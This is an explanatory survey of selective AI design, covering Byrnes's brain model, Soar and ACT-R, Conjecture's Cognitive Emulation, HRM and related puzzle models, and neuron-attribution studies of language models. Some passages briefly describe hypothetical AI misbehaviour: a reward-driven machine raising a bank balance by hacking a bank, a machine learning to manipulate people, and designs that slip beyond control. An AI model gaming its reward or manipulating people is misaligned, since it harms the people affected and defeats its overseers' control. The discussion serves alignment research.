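Curiosity belongs in group A because a learner that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. Byrnes thinks developers could probably switch it off later, since a machine that already knows a lot will look for information whenever that helps with some other goal. He is less sure that attention to people belongs in the group, but suspects that a machine with curiosity alone would lack direction and might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

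The boundary between groups A and B determines how much a designer can leave out, and the evidence for it is informal. Byrnes's main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who master language, science and elaborate planning without the usual social instincts. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. These cases show that general intelligence can survive large changes in social drives, but not that it would survive without any social drives, because Byrnes himself thinks sociopaths retain some social instincts, and all these people grew up among others who had the usual ones. SM's case is also not a clean test of losing part of the steering subsystem, because Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem.

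### Choosing motives and not skills

If Byrnes is right, a designer could choose a machine's motives much more directly than its skills. The learning subsystem picks up skills in training, as neural networks do, and has no separate component for chess or French that an engineer could leave out. But someone has to write the rewards, so a programmer can omit the drive to dominate others by not writing a reward for it.

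A machine built without a drive can still learn about that drive. Byrnes observes that sociopaths can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or fair, but the answers don't motivate them. Likewise, a machine without jealousy could learn to predict jealous people, and to exploit them if that served some other goal. So Byrnes's scheme is little help to a designer who wants a machine that can't manipulate people, rather than one that doesn't want to.

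Byrnes expects developers to use their freedom badly. They want capable machines, so they will build the learning subsystem and group A first. Group B contains the drives that might make a machine care about people, but nobody knows how the brain implements them, and a machine can be very capable without them. Group C is easy to write. For example, a developer who wants a machine to make money will reward it for a rising bank balance, and this will work for a while. Once the machine is competent enough to find unusual strategies, it can also raise the balance by taking out loans or hacking the bank's website. Byrnes adds that nobody yet knows how to write an innate drive, however benign it sounds, that would definitely keep such a machine under control.

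This forecast applies to machines that learn mainly from rewards. To show that motives come from the steering subsystem, Byrnes uses the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games. If its reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves and would never start fighting for justice. But language models acquire much of their behaviour by imitating human text, and they can act helpfully without anyone having written a brainstem-like reward for helpfulness. Byrnes agrees that they are a different case and says that imitation arguably helps them follow instructions sensibly. He expects developers to move to more brain-like designs eventually. The Asterisk essay acknowledges that if they don't, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

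### What the variety of brain cells shows

The most systematic evidence for the division comes from counting types of brain cell. Several teams mapped the whole mouse brain by recording which genes are active in each cell. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had long expected the greatest variety to be in the cortex, which one of them estimated might contain 1,000 types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains the finding with Byrnes's two subsystems. A general learner can grow by adding copies of the same few components, but a collection of special-purpose rules needs different components for different rules.

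Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as two power laws. If a region has *N* neurons of *T* types, then *T* = *cN*ᵃ, where *c* is a constant and the exponent *a* measures how quickly variety grows with size. They report that the exponent is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types if the exponent were 0.2, and 16 times as many if it were 1.2.

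The counts fit Byrnes's theory well, but they also fit others. Swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence, in time with breathing, and Chen and Macosko use it as an example of behaviour that needs specialised cells. A brainstem that controls hundreds of such behaviours would need many cell types whether or not it also trained the cortex. Uniform cell types also don't show that the cortex starts out blank, since evolution could have wired the same types differently in different places. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains evolved, specialised structure. If they are right, an engineer who copied only a general learning procedure might leave out some human abilities along with the drives.

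Chen and Macosko count the thalamus among the highly diverse regions but don't list it in either subsystem. The atlases cover mice, not people. Other teams produced several of the atlases independently, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the concept and for help during the writing.

Experiments that intervene on the steering regions give stronger evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or a response like the one to social isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These results show that small groups of cells can switch a drive on, but van Bree's complaint applies here too, because knowing which cells trigger a drive doesn't explain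 how it works. A test on a microprocessor showed that neuroscientists' usual methods can fail to find the mechanism even in a system whose workings are fully known.

A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. The Asterisk essay describes dopamine neurons that respond differently depending on whether a note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, and that stop giving this feedback when the bird sings to a potential mate. The wish to copy a song may be innate, but the reward also depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, so a designer who copied only the innate part would miss part of the motive. The essay supports Byrnes's approach but calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and suggests that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

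### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A designer might also borrow from the brain to add a capability. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this for solving puzzles. They took three principles from neuroscience: higher brain areas guide lower ones, the higher ones work more slowly, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first answer. Their network, HRM, has two modules.

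1. The fast module updates its internal state several times, while the slow module's state stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates once, using the fast module's result, and this gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few such cycles, the network produces a proposed answer.
4. An outer loop runs the whole process again from where it left off, up to 16 times. During training, the software adjusts the weights after every pass.

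HRM has 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger reasoning model, scored 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues also compared the trained network with the mouse brain, using a measure called the participation ratio. It is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table showing how the units' activity varies together. The result is *n* if the activity varies equally along *n* dimensions and 1 if it varies along only one. For the three correlated tests in arithmetic, chess and French, whose eigenvalues were 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it would be 1.3. After training, HRM's slow module had a participation ratio of 90 and its fast module 30, whereas the two were nearly equal before training. Wang and colleagues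 call the slow module's lead, a factor of about 3.0, a close match to the factor of 2.25 in mouse cortex, which is generous because 3.0 is a third higher. They say that the evidence is correlational and that they have not shown the model needs this difference between its modules.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested which components produced the score in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The team first confirmed that the model worked. HRM got 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer of the same size, the standard kind of network behind language models, and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two scored about the same. HRM's remaining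 advantage may not be due to the hierarchy, since HRM uses more computation than a transformer with the same number of weights.

The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training this way. When given only one pass to answer, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the example grids from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out another 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%, down from 41%. Most of its skill therefore came from training on those particular puzzles, and it could not attempt a puzzle whose identifying code it hadn't met in training.

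The brain arguably deserves some credit, since looping signals were one of the three principles, but an engineer could have taken this useful component from an earlier design without looking at a brain. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer already had a similar loop and a similar way of deciding when to stop.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and dropped the biological reasoning altogether. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model has one small network instead of two and at most 7 million weights in the versions that did best. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.4% on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, on which HRM had scored 55.0%. Going back to two separate networks lowered the new model's Sudoku score to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients, which Wang and colleagues had defended partly as more biologically plausible, caused a larger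 drop, to 56.5%.

The new model does keep one feature of HRM, its two internal states. Its score dropped to 71.9% with one state and 77.6% with seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that one state holds the current answer and the other holds the working, so a model with only one state either loses its answer or has to store it with the working. The two-part design was a good idea, but probably not because it resembles the brain's hierarchy. Recursion doesn't account for all of the new model's score. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, attribute a substantial part of it to solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

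For selective design, it matters even more whether HRM's modules do the jobs their designers assigned them. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested this by changing the two modules' states while the network was working. In Sudoku, the slow module's state held the developing solution. Freezing it near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast module's state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast module's state held the route for most of the process. Replacing it with the state from a different maze, from the fourth step onwards, lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the slow module's state this way had little effect until the last step, although wiping it throughout did more damage than wiping the fast module's.

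A designer who builds a "planner" and a "worker" therefore can't assume that training will keep them in those roles. The division did help Rodrigues and Kang by giving them two states they could change separately. They suggest that hierarchy may be worth having because it makes a network easier to study, even though a network without it did slightly better than HRM at Sudoku.

### How much copying the brain has helped

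Despite one disappointing model, neuroscience has sometimes helped engineers. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system, an early success of modern AI, drew on the way the hippocampus replays past experience and on a theory of learning from dopamine signals. But *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, by a researcher who came to AI from cognitive science, concludes that attempts to build directly on the brain have generally not been the most effective. In the researcher's experience, cognitive science has helped more by teaching people how to design experiments, rule out alternative explanations and reduce a complicated ability to its essentials.

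One case is the ability of language models to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Researchers had previously produced this ability with specially arranged training data, so its appearance in models trained on ordinary text was surprising. Stephanie Chan, whose doctorate was in computational neuroscience, suspected that it came from two well-known features of language. Many words are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. Chan trained networks from scratch on data in which she could adjust both features, and found that the two together were enough for the networks to learn new categories from examples. Designers can use this result to decide which features of the data to change, and finding it required no knowledge of how a brain does the same thing.

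This is one researcher's judgement, and it applies best to the parts of AI where engineers have already made great progress without the brain. The Asterisk essay distinguishes a network's architecture, its rule for learning from errors and the signals it learns from. HRM borrowed its architecture and learning rule from the brain, but the essay argues that neuroscience still has the most to offer on the third, which is where Byrnes's steering subsystem belongs. Rewarding curiosity, for example, has already helped programs win *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game they had long failed at. Nobody can yet test compassion or guilt in the same way, because nobody knows how to calculate the reward.

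## Building a system from parts that are understood

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's designers gave each of its two modules a job, but training determined what the modules did. The most direct way to prevent this is to write every part by hand, or at least to limit what each part can do before adding it to the system. Researchers have tried writing the parts by hand since the early 1980s in programs called cognitive architectures. These model the fixed parts of a mind, such as memory and action selection, and use knowledge that someone supplies separately.

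### One cycle of Soar

Two of the best-known architectures are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started at Carnegie Mellon University, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed there. Both store skills as rules that pair a condition with an action, as Young and O'Shea's model of subtraction did. Suppose Soar is controlling a simulated fighter pilot on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar.

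1. **Input.** Soar adds the aircraft's position and speed to its working memory, which holds facts about the current situation and already contains the pilot's mission.
2. **Matching.** Every rule whose conditions fit the contents of working memory fires. One rule labels the aircraft as close. Others propose actions, such as identifying the aircraft or continuing the patrol.
3. **Selecting.** Further rules express preferences, for example that identifying an unknown aircraft is better than continuing the patrol. Soar uses them to pick one action.
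4. **Acting.** The rules for that action send a radio request and record in working memory that the pilot is waiting for an answer.
5. **Learning.** If no rule settles which action is better, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and may simulate both actions to solve it. It then traces which facts the answer depended on and turns them into a new rule, so the same situation won't hold it up again.

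ACT-R works in a similar way but fires only one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds, to match the speed of human thought. When several rules fit, it usually picks the one with the highest utility. After each reward *R*, it updates a rule's utility from *U* to *U* + *α*(*R* − *U*), where *α* is the learning rate. If *α* is 0.2, a reward of 10 raises a rule's utility from 2 to 3.6.

ACT-R also models forgetting. The basic activation of a stored fact is ln(Σ *t*⁻ᵈ), where the sum runs over every past use of the fact, *t* is the number of seconds since that use, and *d* is normally 0.5. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If recall requires an activation of at least −2, the program will usually fail to recall this fact. To improve the machine's memory, a designer can lower *d* to 0.25, which raises the fact's activation to about −1.2. The designer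 can also calculate in advance how the change will affect every other fact.

### Adding and leaving out rules

A designer chooses what such a system can do by choosing which rules and facts to write, as in the carry-rule example but on a larger scale. Someone who wants a pilot that never fires missiles can search the program for every rule about missiles.

Learning complicates this, because the rules that Soar writes summarise conclusions it could already reach more slowly. Suppose the designer deletes the preference for identifying unknown aircraft but keeps the knowledge that makes it sensible, such as the fact that unknown aircraft may attack. The program will get stuck once, work out the preference and write the missing rule. To leave a capability out of a system that learns, the designer has to leave out everything the system could derive it from. Omitting an output is more reliable,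 because a program that has no command for releasing a missile cannot gain one by reasoning.

People can also add capabilities after the designer has finished. Laird's group built a Soar agent called Rosie that learned dozens of games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. Rosie stored each new skill as structures that people could read, but the designers had not chosen those skills in advance.

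### What the handwritten systems achieved

In October 1997, a Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour simulated military exercise. It had about 5,200 rules and flew 722 scheduled missions, accepting new orders in flight and coordinating with other simulated pilots. Researchers have used ACT-R to model how long people take on many laboratory tasks and which mistakes they make. ACT-R's theory of skill also led to Cognitive Tutor, software that teaches algebra by comparing each of a student's steps with rules for correct steps and common errors. A large randomized trial by the RAND Corporation, published in 2014, found no significant effect in the first year that schools used the Cognitive Tutor curriculum, but a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations among high school students in the second. The curriculum also included a textbook and new classroom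 methods, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone.

These systems were real achievements, and people understood their parts, but people had to write a great deal more for each new job. TacAir-Soar's rules were of little use outside military aviation. The rules also worked only if something else supplied a description of the surroundings. A flight simulator can give a program an aircraft's distance directly, whereas a household robot sent to fetch milk from the fridge gets millions of numbers from a camera. Nobody has written rules that reliably turn those numbers into "a jug of milk behind the orange juice" in an unfamiliar kitchen, though trained networks now do this kind of task well.

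The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes early AI researchers as seeking a working theory of cognition and not finding one. This is fair if "working theory" means one from which someone could build general intelligence. ACT-R contains working theories of narrower things, such as how recall fades with time, and a designer can use these to choose how well a machine remembers. But these theories explain almost nothing about how to recognise an object such as a milk jug.

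### Cognitive Emulation

A less strict version of this route allows some trained parts but keeps them few and limited. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed this in 2023 under the name Cognitive Emulation. The company wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess," but it did not intend to copy neurons. A part could be ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it did what human reasoning would do at that point and had no unexplained side effects.

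Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how, which covers most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted designers to use as little as possible and to record where it was. It modeled this on the programming language Rust, which normally prevents a program from misusing memory. A programmer who needs to bypass this protection must mark the code "unsafe", so that anyone looking for a memory error knows where to start.

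Conjecture intended to limit the system's capabilities by making it human-like. It argued that people have long experience of organising work among agents of human ability, and that laws and institutions assume such agents. As a test, it proposed that replacing a person with an emulation in any scheme that involves people should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. It also expected that designers could leave out most emotions, values and desires, much as Hawkins hoped to do by copying only the neocortex. Its evidence was that people can direct their effort at almost anything, including finishing a video game a fraction of a second faster.

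The proposal depends on inferring a system's limits from the limits of its parts, which is not generally reliable. Engineers understand a logic gate completely, and a single gate can do almost nothing, but enough gates connected in the right way make a computer that can run any program. So a designer who knows the limits of every part still has to show what the parts can do together. This is easier when the system is small or its connections are very restricted, but Conjecture wanted systems that could speed up scientific research.

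Critics also doubted that the human range is safe or that a system would stay in it. One reader replied that society clearly does not know how to keep powerful people and companies from behaving recklessly, and cited the race between AI developers that Conjecture had complained about. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, said in a 2023 interview that he expected changing some variables would be a straightforward way to make an emulation superhuman, and that this would be fatal. Safety would then depend on whoever controlled those variables, much as it does with ordinary AI systems.

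Another critic suggested a practical use for the scheme. A language model that coordinates the work could be trained without any computer code, so that it has to describe in English any program it needs. A person or a second, specialised model would then write the program. The whole system could still program, but someone could read each request and refuse it, which may be what the designer wanted. Nobody would need to understand how either model works inside.

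Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying it didn't want to help competitors build more powerful systems. It also conceded that understandable systems would be slower to build, and compared them to the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. In its roadmap for 2025, the company called its work "cognitive software". It planned to assemble small, tested procedures around calls to language models. A readable emulation of human thinking had become the last of five phases, and Leahy said he was most confident in the first three.

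The roadmap also aimed at selective design by teaching a model chosen facts while keeping out unwanted ones, such as human psychology from programmers' comments in code. But training a suitable model from scratch was too expensive, so the company worked on fine-tuning existing ones. Leahy said it could afford neither the computers nor a new research team. Conjecture does not appear to have published a working emulation with the limits it proposed in 2023. The idea has therefore had no real test, and what happened is better evidence of the cost of such research than of whether the approach could work.

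### An irreducible mass of particulars

In March 2026, an exchange on the forum LessWrong raised the question of whether any amount of money would be enough to build a system this way. Zack Davis imagined "masters of mind-engineering" who could write code that does the same work as each part of the brain in a purer form. Davis did not think anyone was close to this and called the project completely intractable. Davis complained that developers had reached very capable AI anyway, by becoming skilled at fitting networks to data.

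A long reply disputed that the purer code exists. After discussing the history of handwritten AI and the problem of fetching milk, it turned to ordinary software. It attributed Microsoft Word's enormous size to people wanting to put any kind of text, table or picture anywhere on a page without learning rules. The typesetting program TeX produces beautiful documents with far less code, but its users have to learn a strict system. The reply argued that the world doesn't follow a designer's system either, so a competent mind needs a huge number of particular facts, habits and exceptions, and the only compact description of such a mind is the procedure that trained it.

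The reply supports this by comparing sizes. It estimates that Windows and Office together have about 400 million lines of code and notes that a small early language model has about 400 million weights. The match is probably a coincidence, since the units are so different. A line of 40 characters takes up 320 bits, and a weight usually takes 16 or 32.

The history is better evidence, at least about adding capabilities. Nobody is going to write out by hand everything a language model knows. But the contrast between Word and TeX also suggests when writing a system by hand can succeed. Designing a machine with only a few capabilities, to work under conditions the designer can control, is much more like writing TeX than writing Word.

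The argument is much weaker against leaving capabilities out, because a system's size doesn't determine how easily it can be separated into parts. A telephone directory with a million entries can't be compressed into a few rules, but anyone can delete one entry without affecting the others. A good cipher fits on a few pages, yet changing a single step will usually scramble its whole output. So even if competence is an irreducible mass of particulars, designers might still be able to sort it into parts and remove some of them.

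People have done such sorting by hand. Since 1984, the Cyc project has written down common-sense knowledge as tens of millions of statements, grouped into separate contexts that a program can include or ignore. Cyc never became as competent as a language model, and its developers could sort the statements because they had written them. The project shows that a very large body of knowledge can have removable parts, but it doesn't show that training would produce them.

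The reply also claims that facts and program logic are mixed together and inherently hard to separate. If this is true of trained networks, it would be a serious obstacle to selective design, but the reply includes no measurement of it. One reader answered that even Word relies on simple structures that programmers reuse, and that most of its messy detail matters only locally. Someone who understands those structures can change Word without knowing all of it. Which description better fits trained networks is an empirical question, and researchers have found some networks that divide into modules without anyone planning it.

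The two sides are closer than they first appear. The reply grants that people might come to understand the brain as a set of general-purpose networks, each learning from the outputs of others. They would know what each network learns to do and how it connects to the rest, but not how it works inside. This might be enough for a designer who wants to leave something out. In two recent experiments, researchers tried to build systems at roughly this level, assigning some functions to particular parts and leaving the rest to training.

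### What training left out

In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) built a small reasoning system with 4 to 6 million weights and asked whether each part's function would emerge in training or had to be written explicitly. The system's main task was to follow a series of rearrangements of five objects and report the final order. It passed its internal state through the same network repeatedly and could learn when to stop.

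The network learned to solve the puzzles during training. To check that its answers depended on its internal state, the researchers paused it partway through two puzzles and swapped the states. In one family of puzzles, the answer followed the transplanted state in 83–92% of cases and never reverted to the original puzzle's answer. The other family had failed an earlier check of whether its puzzles required step-by-step computation.

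The researchers then gave the puzzles different values. A random 15% were worth eight points and the rest one point, so the valuable ones carried 59% of all the points. The system had a limited number of passes and could score more by using them on the valuable puzzles. Each puzzle had a label showing its value, which the researchers fed into the stopping mechanism. They trained the whole system together, but the correlation between a puzzle's value and the number of passes used on it was −0.01. During training, the network had come to discard information that didn't help it solve puzzles. A probe, a small detector trained to read one property from a network's activity, could recover the value perfectly from the network's input but much less well from its trained state.

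In an exploratory test, the network did worse when mistakes on valuable puzzles counted eight times as much in training, even on those puzzles, where it scored 0.786 instead of 0.931. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues attribute this to a loss of usable data. When a few examples have very large weights, training becomes as noisy as it would be with fewer examples. The effective fraction of the data is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight, which here is 2.05² / 10.45, or 40%.

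A short formula succeeded where training had failed. For each puzzle, the researchers' allocator picks the number of passes *n* that maximises

*s* × *p*(*n*) − *λn*,

where *s* is the puzzle's value, *p*(*n*) the estimated chance of solving it in *n* passes, and *λ* the cost of one pass. Suppose a pass costs 0.2 points and one more would raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%. The extra pass is worth 0.1 points on an ordinary puzzle, so the allocator stops, but 0.8 points on a valuable one, so it continues.

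| How the system divided its passes | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Equally among puzzles | 0.467 |
| By difficulty | 0.546 |
| By the formula, using value | 0.698 |

The formula meets the three conditions for selective design because it does one job, its designers know what that job is, and they can delete it without changing the network that solves the puzzles. It still relies on trained estimates of *p*(*n*), and a simpler handwritten rule without them scored about 0.06 lower.

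The finding that value "must be computed" is narrow, because Arrabal-Campos and colleagues made a puzzle's value independent of its content. Nothing the network learned about solving puzzles could help it recognise the valuable ones. In ordinary life, important problems often look different from trivial ones, so a network trained on such problems might learn to spend more effort on the important ones without a separate formula. The researchers say they did not test this.

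Their result about stopping shows how easily researchers can misjudge what a part contributes. When the network chose when to stop, it scored 0.921, far above the formula's 0.698, which looked like strong evidence that it was monitoring its own thinking. A later audit traced the gap to how the researchers had read the answers. In the self-stopping runs, the answer came from a weighted mixture of the states after every pass, whereas in the others it came from a single state. The output layer had been trained only on mixtures. When every run was read the same way, giving each puzzle another puzzle's stopping schedule lowered the score by only 0.0011. The network had learned a useful general schedule, but almost nothing about how much work each puzzle needed.

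The system also had a control component modelled on the brain chemicals that adjust whole regions at once. The researchers tried versions based on waves, diffusion and fluid flow, and accuracy was about the same with each. A small trained network with the same inputs and outputs controlled the system at least as well. The advantage of a physics-based version is that its designers can prove mathematically that it will remain stable under stated conditions. A designer might reasonably choose it for that guarantee alone, since it performs as well or nearly as well.

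Parts that work separately may also interfere with one another during training. In another task, the system had to look up links in a table given with each problem and follow them one after another. The plain network learned the lookup perfectly within 15,000 training steps. With the repeating loop attached, its answers were still no better than chance after 30,000 steps on the same kind of data. The loop was meant to follow the links, but it apparently kept the network from learning to look them up. The two versions also differed in one other component, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. Even so, a designer would not have predicted this failure from knowing what each part was for.

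### Experts with assigned jobs

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried to give separate jobs to parts of a full language model. They made four copies, called experts, of the processing block in each layer of a pretrained model. Each expert corresponds to a network of regions that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain: one for language, one for logic and other demanding problems, one for social reasoning, and one for knowledge of the world and longer stretches of meaning. A router in each layer assigns each word or piece of a word to an expert.

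The researchers trained the system in three stages. They first trained the experts on about 3,000 worked examples in which another AI model had labelled each step by the kind of thinking it involved. Each expert learned only from the steps with its own label. They then trained the router to send text to the right expert. Finally, they trained everything together on a much larger, unlabelled set of instructions, and the experts mostly kept their specialities even though nothing required them to.

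The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Without the logic expert, the model did much worse on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics). Removing the social expert did not harm these scores in the same way. The damage was therefore selective, at least for mathematics. A full double dissociation would also need a social task on which the model does much worse without the social expert but not without the logic expert.

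The experts stayed more specialized than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's modules did, probably because the labelled examples guided each one toward its role early in training. Gradient routing, a method for choosing capabilities during training, takes this idea further by controlling which parts of a network can learn from which data. It is less clear whether the separation depended on taking the four categories from neuroscience, because labels such as law, cooking, medicine and sport might have produced equally separate experts. To test this, researchers would have to train the same model with categories that match no known division of the brain.

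A more basic weakness, for someone who wants to leave out mathematics altogether, is that all four experts began as copies of a model that had already learned some mathematics in pretraining. Deleting the logic expert removes the part the router had learned to use for mathematical problems, but the other three may still hold much of what the original model had learned. A little further training might be enough to restore the mathematical ability.

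## Finding the mechanism behind a capability in a trained network

AlKhamissi and colleagues assigned functions to the experts in their model and then checked that the experts still performed them. Nobody assigns functions to the parts of an ordinary language model, so anyone who wants to remove an ability has to find out which parts produce it, as with arithmetic. Researchers have a big advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number the network computes, change any one of them, and run the same input again. But a model with 24 billion weights has about 1.3 million neurons, and testing each one separately on a thousand questions would take over a billion runs.

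### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids most of this work by estimating the importance of every neuron at once. It starts with two nearly identical prompts that have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The network processes both in much the same way, since it has to read digits, detect a plus sign and produce a number each time. The differences between the two runs should therefore include whatever leads to 101 in one case and 102 in the other.

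1. Run the network on the original prompt and record each neuron's activation, which is the number it passes on.
2. Run it on the alternative prompt, and subtract each neuron's second activation from its first.
3. Measure how strongly the network favours the original answer over the alternative one. This is the answer score.
4. Calculate the gradient of the answer score with respect to each neuron's activation. It shows how a small change in the activation would affect the score.
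5. Multiply the difference from step 2 by the gradient from step 4.

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 higher on the original prompt and its gradient is 2.0, the method predicts that the neuron shifts the score by 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 towards the original answer. A neuron gets a low result if its activation differs between the prompts but nothing later in the network uses the difference, or if the answer depends heavily on the neuron but its activation is the same for both prompts.

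The result is only a prediction, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes. If the neuron's influence levels off after a change of 0.2, the true shift is 0.4. Researchers therefore check the prediction by ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual replacements for a neuron's activation: zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. Researchers also sometimes add random noise, and the choice among these methods greatly affects the results.

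### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT used attribution patching to ask whether language models divide their abilities the way human brains do. They chose 46 tasks from four domains, and each domain relies on a different network of regions in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

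The team studied six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they added up the attributions over hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs and listed the top 0.1% of neurons (between 1,311 and 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

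If each list has 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 457 of them, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 117. Two lists drawn at random from two million neurons would share about two. So even tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons, and tasks in different domains share far more than chance would produce. The domains are still real groupings. When a clustering program sorted the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups came close to the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

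Han and colleagues then tested the lists by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those from the alternative version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from the domain's own neurons (points) | Loss they cause in other domains (points) | Loss from other domains' neurons (points) |
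|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning dominates the 25.9-point average because it has the most tasks, and so accounts for 380 of the 580 possible pairings of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

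Language separates most cleanly from the rest. The team illustrated this by asking one model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they switched off its language neurons, the model gave the right physics in faulty English, and when they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it got the physics wrong in good English. This has the form of a double dissociation, but it is a single example, and the team switched off many more neurons than in the main experiment.

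The result for social reasoning is weak. Social neurons mattered more to other social tasks than to anything else, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). The small number of tasks can't fully explain this, since physical reasoning also had nine tasks and its result was significant. The social tasks may have less in common, as they range from guessing an emotion to working out which of two people is the boss. The study is therefore least helpful on social reasoning, the domain that matters most to a designer who wants a machine without theory of mind.

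### Shared words or shared mechanisms

Tasks in the same domain also share a vocabulary. Physical tasks mention charcoal and swimming pools, while social tasks mention friends and feelings, so the neurons might be responding to the topic. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 got both versions of a prompt right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% of the time on formal tasks, 5% on physical tasks and 9% on social tasks. The three reasoning scores were below the 25% expected by chance because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

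The test materials alone evidently don't produce the pattern. But GPT-2 is not an ideal comparison, because attribution patching finds little in a network that gives the same answer to both prompts, however its neurons respond to topics. A more direct control compared neuron overlap with prompt similarity. Sorting the tasks by similarity of meaning, as measured by a sentence-comparison model, recovered the four domains about half as well (0.39 instead of 0.78). Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after the team controlled for similar meaning, but the effect was much smaller than when they used cruder measures of similarity. Topic probably explains some of the grouping, and prompt layout may explain some more, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template.

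Han and colleagues suggest that modular organisation may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. Brains might save energy by using few neurons for each task, but training doesn't penalise a network for using many, so networks must specialise for another reason. They propose that specialisation prevents interference between tasks. If the same neurons handled grammar and physics, the two would disrupt each other whenever a sentence required both, and learning more about one could damage the network's grasp of the other.

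This explanation is plausible, but the comparison with brains is less independent than it looks. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, whereas language models learn from text written by people whose brains were already divided in this way. The team also notes that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence of a resemblance. The researchers specialised models in six domains, such as numbers or social life, and compared the models' internal activity with brain scans of people listening to or reading text. In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the specialised models predicted activity in their matching brain regions better than chance, and 12 of these results were individually significant. But these are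 correlations, and a designer can't use them to decide which neurons to remove.

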